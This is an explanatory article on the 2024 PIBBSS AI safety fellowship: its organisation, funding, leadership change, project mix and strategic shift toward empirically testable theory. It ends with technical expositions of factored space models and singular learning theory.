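# The 2024 PIBBSS fellowship and its turn toward theoretical alignment

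## What was the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship, and how was it run?

Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) is a research organisation that brings people from other disciplines into AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded it in 2021. It is now called Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship keeps the old name. Fellows receive funding to spend about three months on an AI safety project. The 2024 fellowship, the third, took place in London between June and September, with twelve fellows, and ended with an online symposium.

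### The premise

In its first call for fellows, for the summer of 2022, PIBBSS asked what we could learn from biological and social systems about designing beneficial AI. The 2024 call restated this idea as a bet that parallels between intelligent behaviour in nature and in machines would explain key aspects of the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what people actually want. The organisers therefore looked for evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists, legal theorists and others who already studied complex behaviour outside AI.

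The 2023 projects illustrate this in practice. According to *Retrospective* (Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, 2024), Matthew Lutz drew on his earlier research into the collective behaviour of predatory army ants to look for abilities that appear in groups of large language models (the text-generating networks behind chatbots) but not in single ones. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, worked out how tort law could make AI developers bear the cost of the risks they create. Nischal Mainali applied geometric methods from neuroscience to language models.

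In the final survey, one 2023 fellow wrote that some regularities of biological neural networks might also exist in artificial ones, but that methods from computational neuroscience do not carry over one-to-one, and some may not translate into anything useful. In an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, PIBBSS argued for involving several disciplines by analogy with vaccines, whose safe development needed immunology, microbiology and epidemiology. The analogy is a fair reason to want several disciplines working on AI safety, but it doesn't show which ones to choose. A large part of the fellowship's purpose is to find out which have something to offer.

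Two areas of AI safety recur in the fellows' work. The first, agent foundations, is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and abstractions are, largely independent of any existing AI system. A typical question, which 2023 fellow Cecilia Wood studied, is whether an agent that can rewrite its own goals will keep a built-in restraint on how hard it pursues them.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained neural network and why. They try to break the network's internal activity into parts, usually called features, that a person can describe in words and use to make testable predictions. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom explain in a study from the 2024 cohort that single neurons mostly make poor features, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

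### Fellows and mentors

PIBBSS pairs fellows from other disciplines with mentors who already work on AI alignment, and each pair develops a project where their fields meet. The 2023 fellowship had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Most mentors took one fellow and some took two, while a handful of fellows worked without a mentor. Ammann and Nešić allowed this only when they were excited about the project and had evidence that the fellow could manage it alone. They thought the arrangement worked well, partly because experienced mentors are scarce in the field.

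PIBBSS says applicants to its 2026 winter fellowship in Cape Town do not need a project of their own, and that the organisers help them find a mentor and develop a project during the interviews. The 2024 call gives no comparable detail about how applicants were matched with mentors.

The retrospective on the 2024 fellowship does not name that year's mentors, and the call mentions John Wentworth, Abram Demski, Jan Kulveit and David "davidad" Dalrymple only as mentors from past years. Clarke, a fellow who came to interpretability from computational cancer research, has publicly thanked Joseph Bloom as mentor, so that pairing is clear. Other pairings can't be reliably inferred from the author lists of papers. For example, Clarke and Bloom wrote their study with Hardik Bhatnagar, but Clarke thanked only Bloom as a mentor.

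### From the call to the symposium

PIBBSS published the call on 12 January 2024, going by the date on Ammann's author page, and closed applications on 4 February. The fellowship was fully funded and aimed at people who had a doctorate or were close to one, but the organisers also encouraged people without those credentials to apply if they had substantial research experience. They were still choosing fellows on 16 February, when Ammann and Nešić posted their review of the previous year.

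How PIBBSS chose its fellows is harder to establish. Its retrospective does not give the number of applicants, so readers cannot calculate an acceptance rate from it. Ryan Kidd, who heads MATS, another training programme for AI safety researchers, gave PIBBSS money and praised its record. But Kidd had seen how hard selection was at MATS, and commented on the Manifund appeal that he was not confident PIBBSS's process was as good as it could be. He urged PIBBSS to describe the process publicly and ask for feedback.

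The programme opened with a retreat. The fellows then spent three months at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office they shared with many other people working on AI safety. They wrote structured reports on their projects as they went. PIBBSS does not describe these reports in its retrospective on 2024, but they probably resembled those of 2023, which fellows submitted at the start, middle and end. Each 2023 report set out the research goal, a plan, an account of how the work would reduce risk, and a "pre-mortem", in which the fellow imagines that the project has failed and asks why.

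The symposium ran online from Tuesday 10 to Friday 13 September. Each speaker had 30 minutes, including questions, and at the end of each day the audience could continue the discussion with a speaker in a separate room. In the announcement, PIBBSS (2024) promised recordings of most talks.

Compared with 2023, fellows had twice as long together in one place but one retreat fewer.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
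|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 18 | 12, including one part-time |
| Mentors | 11 | No total in the retrospective; 9 answered a survey question |
| Shared office | Six weeks in Prague, after a remote first half | Three months in London |
| Retreats | Opening and closing | Opening only |
| Symposium | The first, with about 170 visitors | The second, with 13 speakers |
| Organisers | Two people sharing about 1.5 full-time jobs | A dedicated programme director |

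PIBBSS usually held a closing retreat just before the symposium, but dropped it in 2024 because of its budget. The organisers came to regret this, writing that a clean ending to the programme mattered more than they had expected and that they hoped to bring the retreat back when they had the money. They do not explain why the cohort was a third smaller than the year before.

### Twelve fellows, thirteen speakers

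Public records differ on the 2024 fellowship's dates and on whether it was the second or third. In the symposium announcement, PIBBSS called it the "second iteration" and dated it from June to August. In the retrospective, it is the third and runs from June to September. The retrospective's count is right, since PIBBSS had 20 fellows in 2022 and 18 in 2023. The 2024 symposium was the second, as Ammann and Nešić had introduced the event in 2023, and someone may have confused the two numbers.

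Twelve is the better figure for the size of the cohort, although the symposium programme lists thirteen speakers. The retrospective has entries for twelve fellows, all of whom appear on the programme. The thirteenth speaker is Mainali, a 2023 fellow who spoke about how language models learn from examples in their prompts. The announcement describes the speakers in general as 2024 fellows, but PIBBSS wrote the retrospective after the event and did not include Mainali, who most likely returned as a former fellow to give a talk.

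Shaun Raviv, one of the twelve fellows, was there as a journalist and did not have a research project in the usual sense. Raviv spent the summer studying AI safety to prepare for reporting that would make technical material accessible to a wider public, and gave a symposium talk about what the fellowship had taught and what would come of it. Any output would be journalism, probably some time later, so it makes little sense to judge Raviv's place by the cohort's papers.

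### Who ran it

Nora Ammann was the director when the call went out in January, and Nešić and Lucas Teixeira were already on the team. The leadership changed while the fellowship was running. In *New Executive Team and Board*, Ammann announced a move to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, to become technical specialist on Safeguarded AI. That programme was led by Dalrymple, the former PIBBSS mentor. Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as programme director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

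Nešić, who had led operations since autumn 2022, kept that role. Teixeira, who had joined a little over eight months earlier as research manager for the affiliates, now took charge of all research. Affiliates are researchers whom PIBBSS supports for six months or longer under a separate programme. Ammann joined a new board, as did Weil, the law professor from the 2023 cohort.

The announcement is dated 1 July 2024, but PIBBSS writes in its Manifund appeal that Ammann directed the organisation "until Spring 2024". Both can be true, since the daily work may well have changed hands before the announcement. Ammann mentions that the team had been preparing for the change for a while. The safest single date is 1 July, when PIBBSS made the handover public.

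It is unclear how much the fellows noticed. In 2023 Ammann and Nešić had run the fellowship themselves, and losing one of them partway through would have been serious. In 2024 PIBBSS had hired Clem von Stengel as a dedicated programme director. Von Stengel also invited interesting researchers from LISA and elsewhere in London to semi-regular events, which some fellows reported getting a lot out of. PIBBSS describes the overall response to the appointment as quite positive.

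### Money

PIBBSS thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Cooperative AI Fund and the Foresight Institute for funding the 2024 fellowship, but does not say how much each gave. In its Manifund appeal, PIBBSS estimates that each additional fellow would cost about $30,000 for three months. At that rate, twelve fellows would cost about $360,000. This total is only a rough guide, because PIBBSS warns that its estimates may be too high for larger numbers of fellows, and the cost of one more fellow may not include a share of staff and other fixed expenses.

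The funding was also short-term. Gavin Leech, a donor who had volunteered on the admissions team, commented that PIBBSS usually had less than a year of funding in hand, even though its strategy depends on a few projects succeeding in the long run. The cancelled retreat is consistent with this, as is the organisers' decision in the retrospective to invite expressions of interest for 2025 but delay the official opening until they have the funding.

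### What fellows and mentors thought

Six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their project at 7 out of 10 or higher. Eight of nine were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again, and a majority considered their mentoring more useful than their typical work. These are good results for the organisers. The answers about mentoring again are the most informative, because mentors have other uses for their time and know what a second summer would require of them.

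These figures are limited evidence, though. Only eight mentors answered, so one different answer would change the result by more than twelve percentage points. PIBBSS does not give the total number of mentors, so readers cannot tell whether unhappy mentors failed to reply. The published figure also combines "pretty likely" with "somewhat likely", which is a mild endorsement. Mentors who spent a summer guiding a project are hardly neutral judges of how it turned out. The survey shows that most of the mentors who answered were satisfied. People who had no part in the research would have to judge its quality, and mentors' ratings cannot establish whether fellows would have moved into AI safety anyway.

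PIBBSS published quotations from fellows, chosen by the organisers, but no figures for how many fellows agreed with them. The quoted fellows liked the meals at LISA and being around many people working hard on interesting things. They also found it better than working at home or in an office with no connection to alignment.

The complaints are more informative, because PIBBSS had little reason to publish them unless they mattered. The organisers say the programme needed better cohesion within the cohort, more structured support after the fellowship, and more technical help with experiments. The need for better cohesion is a little surprising, given that the fellows shared an office for three months. But LISA was full of other people, whereas in Prague PIBBSS had provided housing as well as desks, and the 2024 cohort had no closing retreat. These facts may explain the problem, though PIBBSS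 does not make the connection itself.

Technical help was lacking, although PIBBSS considered it one of the organisation's strengths. In the Manifund appeal, PIBBSS wrote that senior people from theoretical fields often lack machine-learning engineering experience, so it paired them with experienced engineers. Its example was Adam Shai, an affiliate, whose experiments had become better and faster with such support. A fellow with three months to learn a new field and run experiments in it needs that help at least as much, and PIBBSS promised to strengthen it for 2025.

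## Did PIBBSS turn toward theory in 2024?

Theoretical alignment research seeks general principles for making AI safe. It includes agent foundations and mathematical theories of how machines learn. Whether PIBBSS turned toward it in 2024 depends on whether one judges by the organisation's strategy or the fellows' projects.

PIBBSS changed its strategy. It began to pick its own research directions and wanted theory that researchers could test on existing AI models. But the fellows' projects, if anything, moved away from theory and toward studying language models.

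### From supporting people to choosing research

In its first two years, PIBBSS mainly found researchers in other fields and supported them for a summer, usually with a mentor. In autumn 2023 it added an affiliate programme for people who already understood AI risk and had their own research plans. PIBBSS offered affiliates $5,000 a month for six months, with a possible extension to a year or more, and expected to hire two to six. Its examples of suitable work still ranged from army ants to decision theory and law, so at first the programme changed the length of support more than the subject matter.

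The first affiliates started in January 2024. In February Ammann and Nešić wrote that since the second half of 2023 they had been moving toward more concrete research directions, which they chose using their own judgement of what was promising. In an April hiring post, PIBBSS (2024) said it was now putting more of its resources into specific research bets and moving away from general field-building and talent programmes. It expected the trend to continue, perhaps faster, and thought it would soon need a new name. PIBBSS had only three full-time staff, so it could not easily add the new work without taking time from its existing work.

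None of this means the chosen bets had to be theoretical. When Ammann stepped down as director that summer, she described the organisation's role as fostering "theoretically ambitious and empirically grounded" research. PIBBSS's Manifund appeal, written while the 2024 fellows were at work, explains what the two halves of that phrase mean.

### Theory that experiments can correct

In the appeal, PIBBSS put significant weight on superintelligent AI arriving within about three to fifteen years. It wanted engineers to be able to talk about AI as civil engineers talk about bridges, giving a precise and very small probability of collapse under a given load. PIBBSS was betting on getting there by understanding trained systems well enough to predict how they will behave. The alternative is to design a system from the top down so that it can act only in ways specified as safe.

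This put PIBBSS between two camps. The first is made up of purely theoretical groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long a centre of agent foundations. PIBBSS agreed with them that safety guarantees for superintelligent AI need substantial new concepts, and that science without theory is likely to fall short. But it saw a larger role for experiments in developing those concepts. It thought researchers could design tests on current models whose results would support theories about AI in general.

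The second camp works directly on current models. PIBBSS shared the camp's liking for quick experiments but had several complaints about its habits. One was that mainstream interpretability researchers made too little effort to rule out alternative explanations and to show that an interpretation matches what the network actually computes. For example, a researcher might find a feature that is active on legal texts and label it "law", when the feature might instead respond to the long sentences in those texts.

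The first research result PIBBSS listed in the appeal was by Adam Shai, an affiliate, and colleagues. They started from computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of what a good predictor has to keep track of, and found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain the structure the theory predicts. PIBBSS wanted theory to produce this kind of testable prediction about real networks.

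Ammann gave the reason for the change in the comments on Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). After two fellowships, she was not entirely happy with the research they had produced. She had seen many intriguing theoretical ideas lead nowhere because nothing forced researchers to make them testable. Theory alone, she wrote, is a poor guide to what to work on next or whether the work is making progress. She hoped PIBBSS could develop very early-stage ideas until they had some evidence behind them and could attract support elsewhere.

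Whether PIBBSS turned toward theory depends on the comparison. It was more theoretical than most groups working on current models, but under its new strategy it aimed for more contact with experiments than in its first two years.

### Safety cases as a reason for basic research

In autumn 2024 PIBBSS's research lead, Lucas Teixeira, posted *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, the fullest public argument for the new approach. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Teixeira and the other writers claim that nobody can yet make a good one for a highly capable AI system, because the science it needs does not exist.

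The essay compares AI with nuclear power. The US regulator requires the designers of a new reactor to show, using theoretical estimates, that its core will suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers model the plant, trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate how likely each sequence is, and work out how uncertain the result is. An official guide specifies which methods and approximations they may use, and each step relies on physics they already trust. The essay likens assessing advanced AI today to estimating the risk of a reactor without knowing nuclear physics.

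The remedy is what the political scientist Donald Stokes called use-inspired basic research. Basic research seeks understanding rather than an immediate fix, but a practical problem can still suggest what to study. Louis Pasteur's work on microorganisms, for example, served both biology and public health. In AI safety, the practical problem would be making a future safety case. People who evaluate AI systems would point out where their arguments lack a foundation, and basic researchers would choose questions that address those gaps.

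This requires the two groups to understand each other, which the essay describes as harder for some fields than others. Applied researchers can readily see why much of interpretability matters for safety. Agent foundations also addresses safety directly, but applied researchers mostly can't follow its language, and its link to present-day systems is unclear, so it needs translators. Neuroscientists and physicists may have useful ideas without knowing that AI safety needs them, so they need an introduction to the field as well as a translator. A fellowship is one way to provide that introduction.

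The reactor comparison makes a good case that a figure like one in 10,000 needs a theory behind it, but it gives much less guidance on which theory AI needs. The essay leaves the details of the safety cases to future work. Its argument for basic research also isn't necessarily an argument for theory, because its examples include both agent foundations and scaling laws, which researchers find by measuring how models improve with size.

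The essay can't have guided the choice of the 2024 projects, because it refers to the veto of SB 1047, a California AI bill, at the end of September 2024, after the fellowship was over. Any influence may have been from the fellowship on the essay, since one of the essay's examples of basic research, factored space models, was the subject of 2024 fellow Magdalena Wache's project.

### Was PIBBSS becoming too mainstream?

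Kidd had the opposite worry, that PIBBSS might now be leaving "blue sky" research for mainstream interpretability. Blue sky research is basic research with a low chance of paying off but potentially large benefits if alignment turns out to be very hard. It was neglected because mainstream funders were moving toward applied work. Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000, the minimum its appeal needed to go ahead, because he thought it mostly supported this kind of research. He wrote that moving to mainstream interpretability could help PIBBSS raise money but would be a mistake, because the field needed a reputable home for "weird ideas".

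Kidd cited no specific projects to support his worry, and the appeal he was commenting on criticises mainstream interpretability at some length. The worry was still reasonable, because an organisation that wants quick tests on current models will tend to favour ideas that are easy to test that way.

Several people from PIBBSS replied. Teixeira wrote that research into new concepts, free from the pressure of short-term applications, was still the central focus, and described recent changes as "updates to the founding vision". On Teixeira's reading, the founders bet that people can learn about future AI, which nobody can examine yet, by studying existing things that resemble it, such as animals and societies. Current neural networks are arguably better stand-ins, but treating them as future AI itself leads to mistakes.

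Teixeira did confirm part of what Kidd suspected. They preferred immediate feedback from current AI systems to the classical approach in agent foundations, which goes from philosophy to mathematics and only then to engineering. Adam Scholl, another commenter, doubted that history supports this preference. Scholl found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon relying much on immediate feedback from the systems of their day, and asked whether PIBBSS would admit such people. Teixeira said it would, but thought Carnot and Shannon had probably gained something from the industrial advances around them. Both agreed that new sciences usually need some kind of evidence, but they disagreed about how quickly it has to come, which matters a great deal in a three-month fellowship.

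Teixeira replied that the affiliate programme took fewer risks and followed the tastes of Teixeira and close colleagues, while the fellowship was meant to be more varied. A selection committee assessed the fellowship's candidates, and mentors made the final decisions. In the same discussion, Nešić said that people who knew PIBBSS well read CVs and letters. Candidates then wrote research proposals as a trial, before interviews and matching with mentors. Teixeira also thought the fellowship should host work outside their own preferences, especially since MIRI had recently changed direction.

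The fellows' projects are therefore weak evidence about PIBBSS's strategy. PIBBSS could have had a clear plan for its affiliates while mentors led the fellows to work on other topics.

Another objection, from a commenter called James, was that even if agent foundations produced good results, AI developers would probably continue with much easier methods. James thought those methods would be enough if AI improved slowly, and that if it improved very fast, people would probably die anyway. Kidd answered that agent foundations might help people oversee alignment research done by AI systems, which James called probably the most persuasive argument for it. This is also a reason to want theory that applied researchers can read, since they are most likely to do the overseeing.

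### What the fellows worked on

PIBBSS published short descriptions of every project in its review of 2023 and its retrospective on 2024. The table sorts the fellows by the main subject of their projects. A project counts as theory if it aims to produce a definition, proof, concept or simplified model that does not depend on any existing AI system. It counts as work on existing models if the fellow ran experiments on them, built methods for them or made claims specifically about them. The third row contains projects on law, governance, social norms, and trust between people and AI.

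| Main subject | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of agents, minds or learning | 9 of 18 (50%): Corlouer, Deane, Howdle, Johnson, Laukaityte, Pelkey, Ringstrom, Soto, Wood | 5 of 12 (42%): Bagiński, Erickson, Liokumovich, Spychala, Wache |
| Existing AI models | 5 of 18 (28%): Angelou, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Lutz, Mainali, Modak | 6 of 12 (50%): Bauer, Clarke, Martinez Suñé, McLean, Sosis, Vallinder |
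| Law, governance and society | 4 of 18 (22%): Cooper, Martin, Oldenburg, Weil | None |
| Journalism | None | 1 of 12 (8%): Raviv |

On this count, the share of theory fell slightly and the share of work on existing models nearly doubled. The fall in theory is too small to mean much, because each fellow in 2024 accounts for eight percentage points. Some classifications are also debatable, but no reasonable sorting produces a clear turn toward theory. Euan McLean's project was largely conceptual, but it is in the second row because it was about consciousness in language models. Moving it to theory would raise the 2024 figure to 50%, but the same reasoning would also move Eleni Angelou's 2023 overview of how to study language models and raise that year's figure to 56%. George Deane and Giles Howdle shared a project in 2023, and counting them once makes theory 47% of that year's total.

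The rise in work on existing models is better supported, because PIBBSS itself reported "more engagement with present-day ML systems" than in 2023.

The kind of theory changed more than the amount. In 2023 it was mostly agent foundations. Martín Soto looked for a decision procedure that is "updateless", meaning roughly that the agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance and does not reconsider it as new information arrives. Soto's algorithm had many of the desired properties but lacked some important ones, and Soto mapped which properties conflict. Aysja Johnson argued that some ways of dividing up the world are natural for an organism because they take less energy to use. Cecilia Wood worked on agents that can rewrite their own goals. On a generous reading, eight of the nine theorists in 2023 worked on agents or minds, and only Guillaume Corlouer worked on the mathematics of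 learning.

In 2024, two fellows clearly worked on agent foundations. Wache studied cause and effect between levels of abstraction, and Mateusz Bagiński examined basic concepts such as mind and agency. Yevgeny Liokumovich and Wesley Erickson studied the mathematics of learning, and Nadine Spychala studied measures of emergence, where a whole has properties that its parts lack. Agent foundations thus went from as many as eight of 18 fellows to two of 12.

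This may have been more than Ammann intended. She wanted empirical machine learning to make up roughly 10 to 15% of each cohort, and above 20% she would have started to worry that PIBBSS was losing something essential. Clarke, Aron Vallinder and Baram Sosis, who all tested language models in 2024, already make up a quarter of the cohort. But Ammann may have been thinking of fellows with a machine-learning background, which would give a lower figure.

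Work on law and society shrank from four fellows in 2023 to none in 2024. The 2023 work included Gabriel Weil's paper on tort law, Sammy Martin's analysis of the misuse of advanced AI, and Ninell Oldenburg's simulation of agents that learn a community's rules by watching others keep or break them. The closest project in 2024 was Vallinder's, which applied ideas about how human cooperation evolves to groups of language models. PIBBSS's 2024 call still asked for economic, political and legal theorists, but Ammann and Nešić had noticed in 2023 that they were having more success with neuroscientists and evolutionary theorists than with people who study societies. PIBBSS does not explain why the category disappeared, but it promised to balance its research directions better in 2025.

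### After 2024

The 2025 fellowship brought social questions back. Alongside the general programme, PIBBSS opened a track for up to six fellows on cooperation between AI systems, with money from the Cooperative AI Foundation. PIBBSS hoped to attract political scientists, anthropologists and organisational psychologists, as well as game theorists and biologists who study collective behaviour.

By early 2026 the organisation was recruiting as PrincInt, short for Principles of Intelligence, a name that leaves out "biological and social systems". That January it began its most theoretical programme, a six-week residency in London run with Iliad, an organisation that promotes applied mathematics in AI alignment. PIBBSS and Iliad wanted people with doctoral-level experience in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. The suggested projects included decision theory and "embedded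 agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Residents were to finish with a research proposal that could win funding for another six to 24 months.

This is the closest match to a turn toward theoretical alignment, though it came more than a year after the 2024 fellowship. It also became partly separate. Iliad replaced the residency with a month-long taught course and a three-month fellowship, and ran the summer 2026 fellowship with PrincInt.

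PrincInt's own research moved toward the theory of neural networks. PrincInt and the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, offered two-year postdoctoral posts on the mathematical foundations of interpretability. *Introducing PIRAMID* (2026) announced an internal PrincInt research division, several of whose leaders had been affiliates. The division uses statistical physics, which describes systems of very many random parts through a few overall quantities, such as the temperature of a gas. One team develops theories of what networks learn, and another builds tools to find and alter what they learn. A third makes artificial datasets whose structure is known in advance, so that researchers can tell when an interpretation is wrong. These datasets address PIBBSS's 2024 complaint about weak hypothesis testing.

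Kidd was therefore partly right. Interpretability became the main subject of the organisation's in-house research, and a 2026 hiring notice included work on some of the field's standard tools. But the approach is far more mathematical than the mainstream interpretability he had in mind, and the residency also included less conventional ideas. The new agenda is connected to the 2024 cohort through Liokumovich, a former fellow who led a discussion for PrincInt on the geometry of networks' internal activity at an April 2026 workshop on the agenda.

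The fellowship itself did not narrow in the same way. PrincInt still wanted neuroscientists, evolutionary biologists, economists and political theorists for the summer 2026 fellowship in London. PIBBSS (2026) extended the list to linguistics, media studies and the humanities more broadly for the winter fellowship in Cape Town, planned for November 2026 to February 2027 with about 20 researchers.

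## What did the theoretical projects produce?

Magdalena Wache's project led to a full paper on causality within three months of the symposium, the most complete result from the five fellows who worked on theory in 2024. Yevgeny Liokumovich reported new results on the mathematics of learning but does not list a paper on them. PIBBSS links only a recorded talk for Wesley Erickson and for Nadine Spychala, and a talk and some work in progress for Mateusz Bagiński. Nischal Mainali, the 2023 fellow who came back to speak, later published a paper on the subject of the talk.

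### Where causal graphs fail

People often describe the same thing at several levels. The speeds of a gas's particles completely determine its temperature, and the pixels of an image determine the position of a cat in it. Similarly, the features that interpretability researchers look for are functions of the activity of many neurons.

The standard tool for reasoning about cause and effect is the causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Researchers who infer the arrows from data usually make two assumptions. Under the Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects once we know its direct causes. Under faithfulness, every independence in the data follows from the arrows rather than from coincidence.

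In *Factored space models* (2024), Scott Garrabrant, Matthias Georg Mayer, Wache and three co-authors point out that when some variables are functions of others, generally no graph meets both conditions. For example, a slightly unreliable thermometer in the gas gives a reading that depends on the particles only through the temperature.

- Once we know the temperature, the particles tell us nothing more about the reading. A faithful graph therefore cannot have an arrow between the particles and the reading.
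- Once we know the particles, we also know the temperature, so the temperature tells us nothing more about the reading. A faithful graph cannot have an arrow between those two either.

This leaves the thermometer's reading with no arrows, so by the Markov condition it should be independent of the gas. That can't be right, because the reading depends on the gas's temperature.

Statisticians already knew about this problem. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) contains the same warning about faithfulness and describes other remedies. For example, Chen and Darwiche showed in 2024 how to remove some of the determined variables from a graph without changing which causal effects researchers can work out. This is useful if nobody needs the removed variables, but much less so for understanding how the two levels relate, since one of them may be removed.

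### Factored space models

A factored space model starts with a list of separate sources of randomness, called factors. The factored space is the set of all combinations of their values, written Ω = Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ωₖ. Every variable, at whatever level of abstraction, is a function on this space. The factors can have any probability distributions but must be independent of each other.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors sufficient to calculate it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

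If we toss two coins with sides marked 0 and 1, their XOR is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The factors are the two tosses. The first coin has the history {1}, the second has {2}, and the XOR has {1, 2} because we need both tosses to calculate it. The coins are structurally independent of each other, but neither is structurally independent of the XOR.

This may look wrong at first, because if both coins are fair, the first coin tells us nothing about the XOR. But that independence depends on the exact probabilities. Suppose the second coin lands on 1 with probability 51%. If the first coin shows 0, the XOR is 1 with probability 51%, and if the first coin shows 1, the XOR is 1 with probability 49%. The first coin and the XOR are now dependent. (The paper biases the first coin instead, which is a slip. As long as the second coin is fair, the first coin and the XOR stay independent.)

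The main theorem is that, in general, two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors. One direction is easy, since variables calculated from separate independent sources must be independent. The harder direction is that whenever two variables' histories overlap, some choice of probabilities makes the variables dependent, as the 51% coin does.

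The theorem also covers independence given a third variable, which requires a conditional version of history. A variable's conditional history is the smallest set of factors that determines it among the possibilities consistent with the third variable's value, and that can still vary independently of the other factors. If we learn that the XOR is 0, the coins must match, so neither can vary independently of the other. Each coin's conditional history is then {1, 2}, so the coins are now dependent.

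The same definition works for the thermometer, where the factors are the particles' speeds and the thermometer's random error. Once we know the temperature, only the error still affects the reading, and the particles' history contains only their speeds. The two histories share no factors, so the reading and the particles are independent given the temperature, as they should be. Once we know the speeds, the temperature is fixed and its history is empty, so the temperature and the reading are independent too.

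### What was new in 2024

Much of this theory is older than the fellowship. Garrabrant had already published finite factored sets, including the concept of history and a version of the main theorem, in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021). Garrabrant wanted to work out from data which variables come first. One variable comes before another if its history is part, but not all, of the other's history.

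For example, suppose both coins are biased, and an observer sees only the first coin, A, and the XOR, B. These are dependent, but the observer cannot tell from a causal graph with only A and B which way the arrow goes. The observer can also calculate a new variable, C, which is whether A and B differ, and C is independent of A. Assuming that this is no coincidence, A and C have separate histories. Since A can be calculated from B and C, every factor in A's history must be in the history of B or C, and none is in C's, so all of them are in B's. By the same argument, B's history also contains C's, which is separate from A's, so A comes before B.

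The 2021 paper expressed this through partitions, ways of dividing a set into groups. The 2024 paper uses random variables on a product space, which statisticians will find more familiar, and presents the theory as an alternative to causal graphs. It shows that the main theorem generalises a classical result about d-separation, the rule for reading independences off a causal graph. PIBBSS credited Wache with formalising the theory comprehensively and making difficult concepts easier to understand. That credit is fair, and the work is valuable for a theory that few people outside agent foundations had used.

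The theory covers only finite spaces, so the particles' speeds in the gas example would have to be rounded to a finite list of values. The paper mentions neural networks as a possible application but does not develop the idea. To apply the theory to a trained network, someone would have to find suitable independent factors, and the definitions do not include a method for finding them.

Causal abstraction, a rival approach, is closer to practical use. It compares two separate causal models, one detailed and one simple, to check whether changes to one have matching effects in the other. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) uses it to describe many existing interpretability methods in a common language. No comparable work from 2025 or 2026 appears to build on factored space models, and the IT University of Copenhagen still lists the factored space models paper as a preprint.

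### Liokumovich and singular learning theory

Liokumovich, a geometer at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory (SLT). SLT is a Bayesian theory of how models learn when many parameter settings give the same behaviour, as in neural networks. Its founder, Sumio Watanabe, worked out how the balance between accuracy and complexity in such models changes as data grows.

Bayesian statisticians judge a model by how probable it makes the data, averaged over all its parameter settings. The average uses a prior, φ(w), which states how plausible each setting w was before anyone saw the data. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this average, so a lower value is better:

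Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Here n is the number of data points and Lₙ(w) is the model's average loss on them. Watanabe showed that for large n

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

- nLₙ(w₀) measures how well the model fits the data at its best parameter setting, w₀.
- λ, the learning coefficient, measures the model's effective complexity near that setting.
- m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that makes a smaller correction.
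- O(1) stands for everything that stays bounded as n grows, including the effect of the prior.

The expansion requires the loss to be a sufficiently smooth function of the parameters. It also requires conditions on the prior and the set of parameters, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) describes as mild.

The complexity terms come from the volume of settings whose expected loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, this volume behaves like c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1), where c is a constant. With n data points, we can distinguish losses down to about 1/n. Substituting ε = 1/n and taking minus the logarithm of the volume gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a constant. A model's complexity penalty is small if many of its settings are nearly as good as the best one.

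In a regular model, different parameter settings give different behaviour, and the loss rises like a bowl around the optimum. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) notes that λ is then half the number of parameters and m is 1, which gives the Bayesian Information Criterion that statisticians have long used to compare models. In singular models, λ is usually smaller.

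Two models with parameters a and b illustrate the difference between regular and singular models. In the regular model, the loss near the optimum is a² + b², so the good settings form a small disc. In the singular model, the loss is a²b², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the good settings form a cross. A very simple neural network has a loss of this form if it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is always zero. The last two rows of the table are for a uniform prior with both parameters between −1 and 1.

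| | Loss a² + b² | Loss a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| Learning coefficient λ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Multiplicity m | 1 | 2 |
| λ log n − (m − 1) log log n at n = 1000 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Share of settings with loss below 1/1000 | 0.08% | 14% |
| Full complexity penalty at n = 1000, ignoring randomness in the data | 7.1 | 2.1 |

If both models fit equally well, the data favour the singular one by a factor of about 160 under the full penalties. Watanabe's leading terms alone give a factor of about 220. The difference comes from the constant and higher-order terms, the subject of Liokumovich's project.

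For regular models, statisticians already know the constant. Grünwald and Roos explain in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) that it involves an integral based on the Fisher information, which measures how much a model's predictions change when its parameters do. The Fisher information also defines the Jeffreys prior, a standard way to spread probability evenly over a model's possible behaviours, no matter how the parameters are labelled. *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* interprets part of the constant as a measure of robustness, meaning how much of the parameter space gives a good model of the data.

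This approach fails in the small network, whose behaviour depends only on the product ab. Because a and b can change together without changing their product, the determinant of the Fisher information is zero everywhere. The usual formula for the Jeffreys prior therefore gives zero for every value of a and b.

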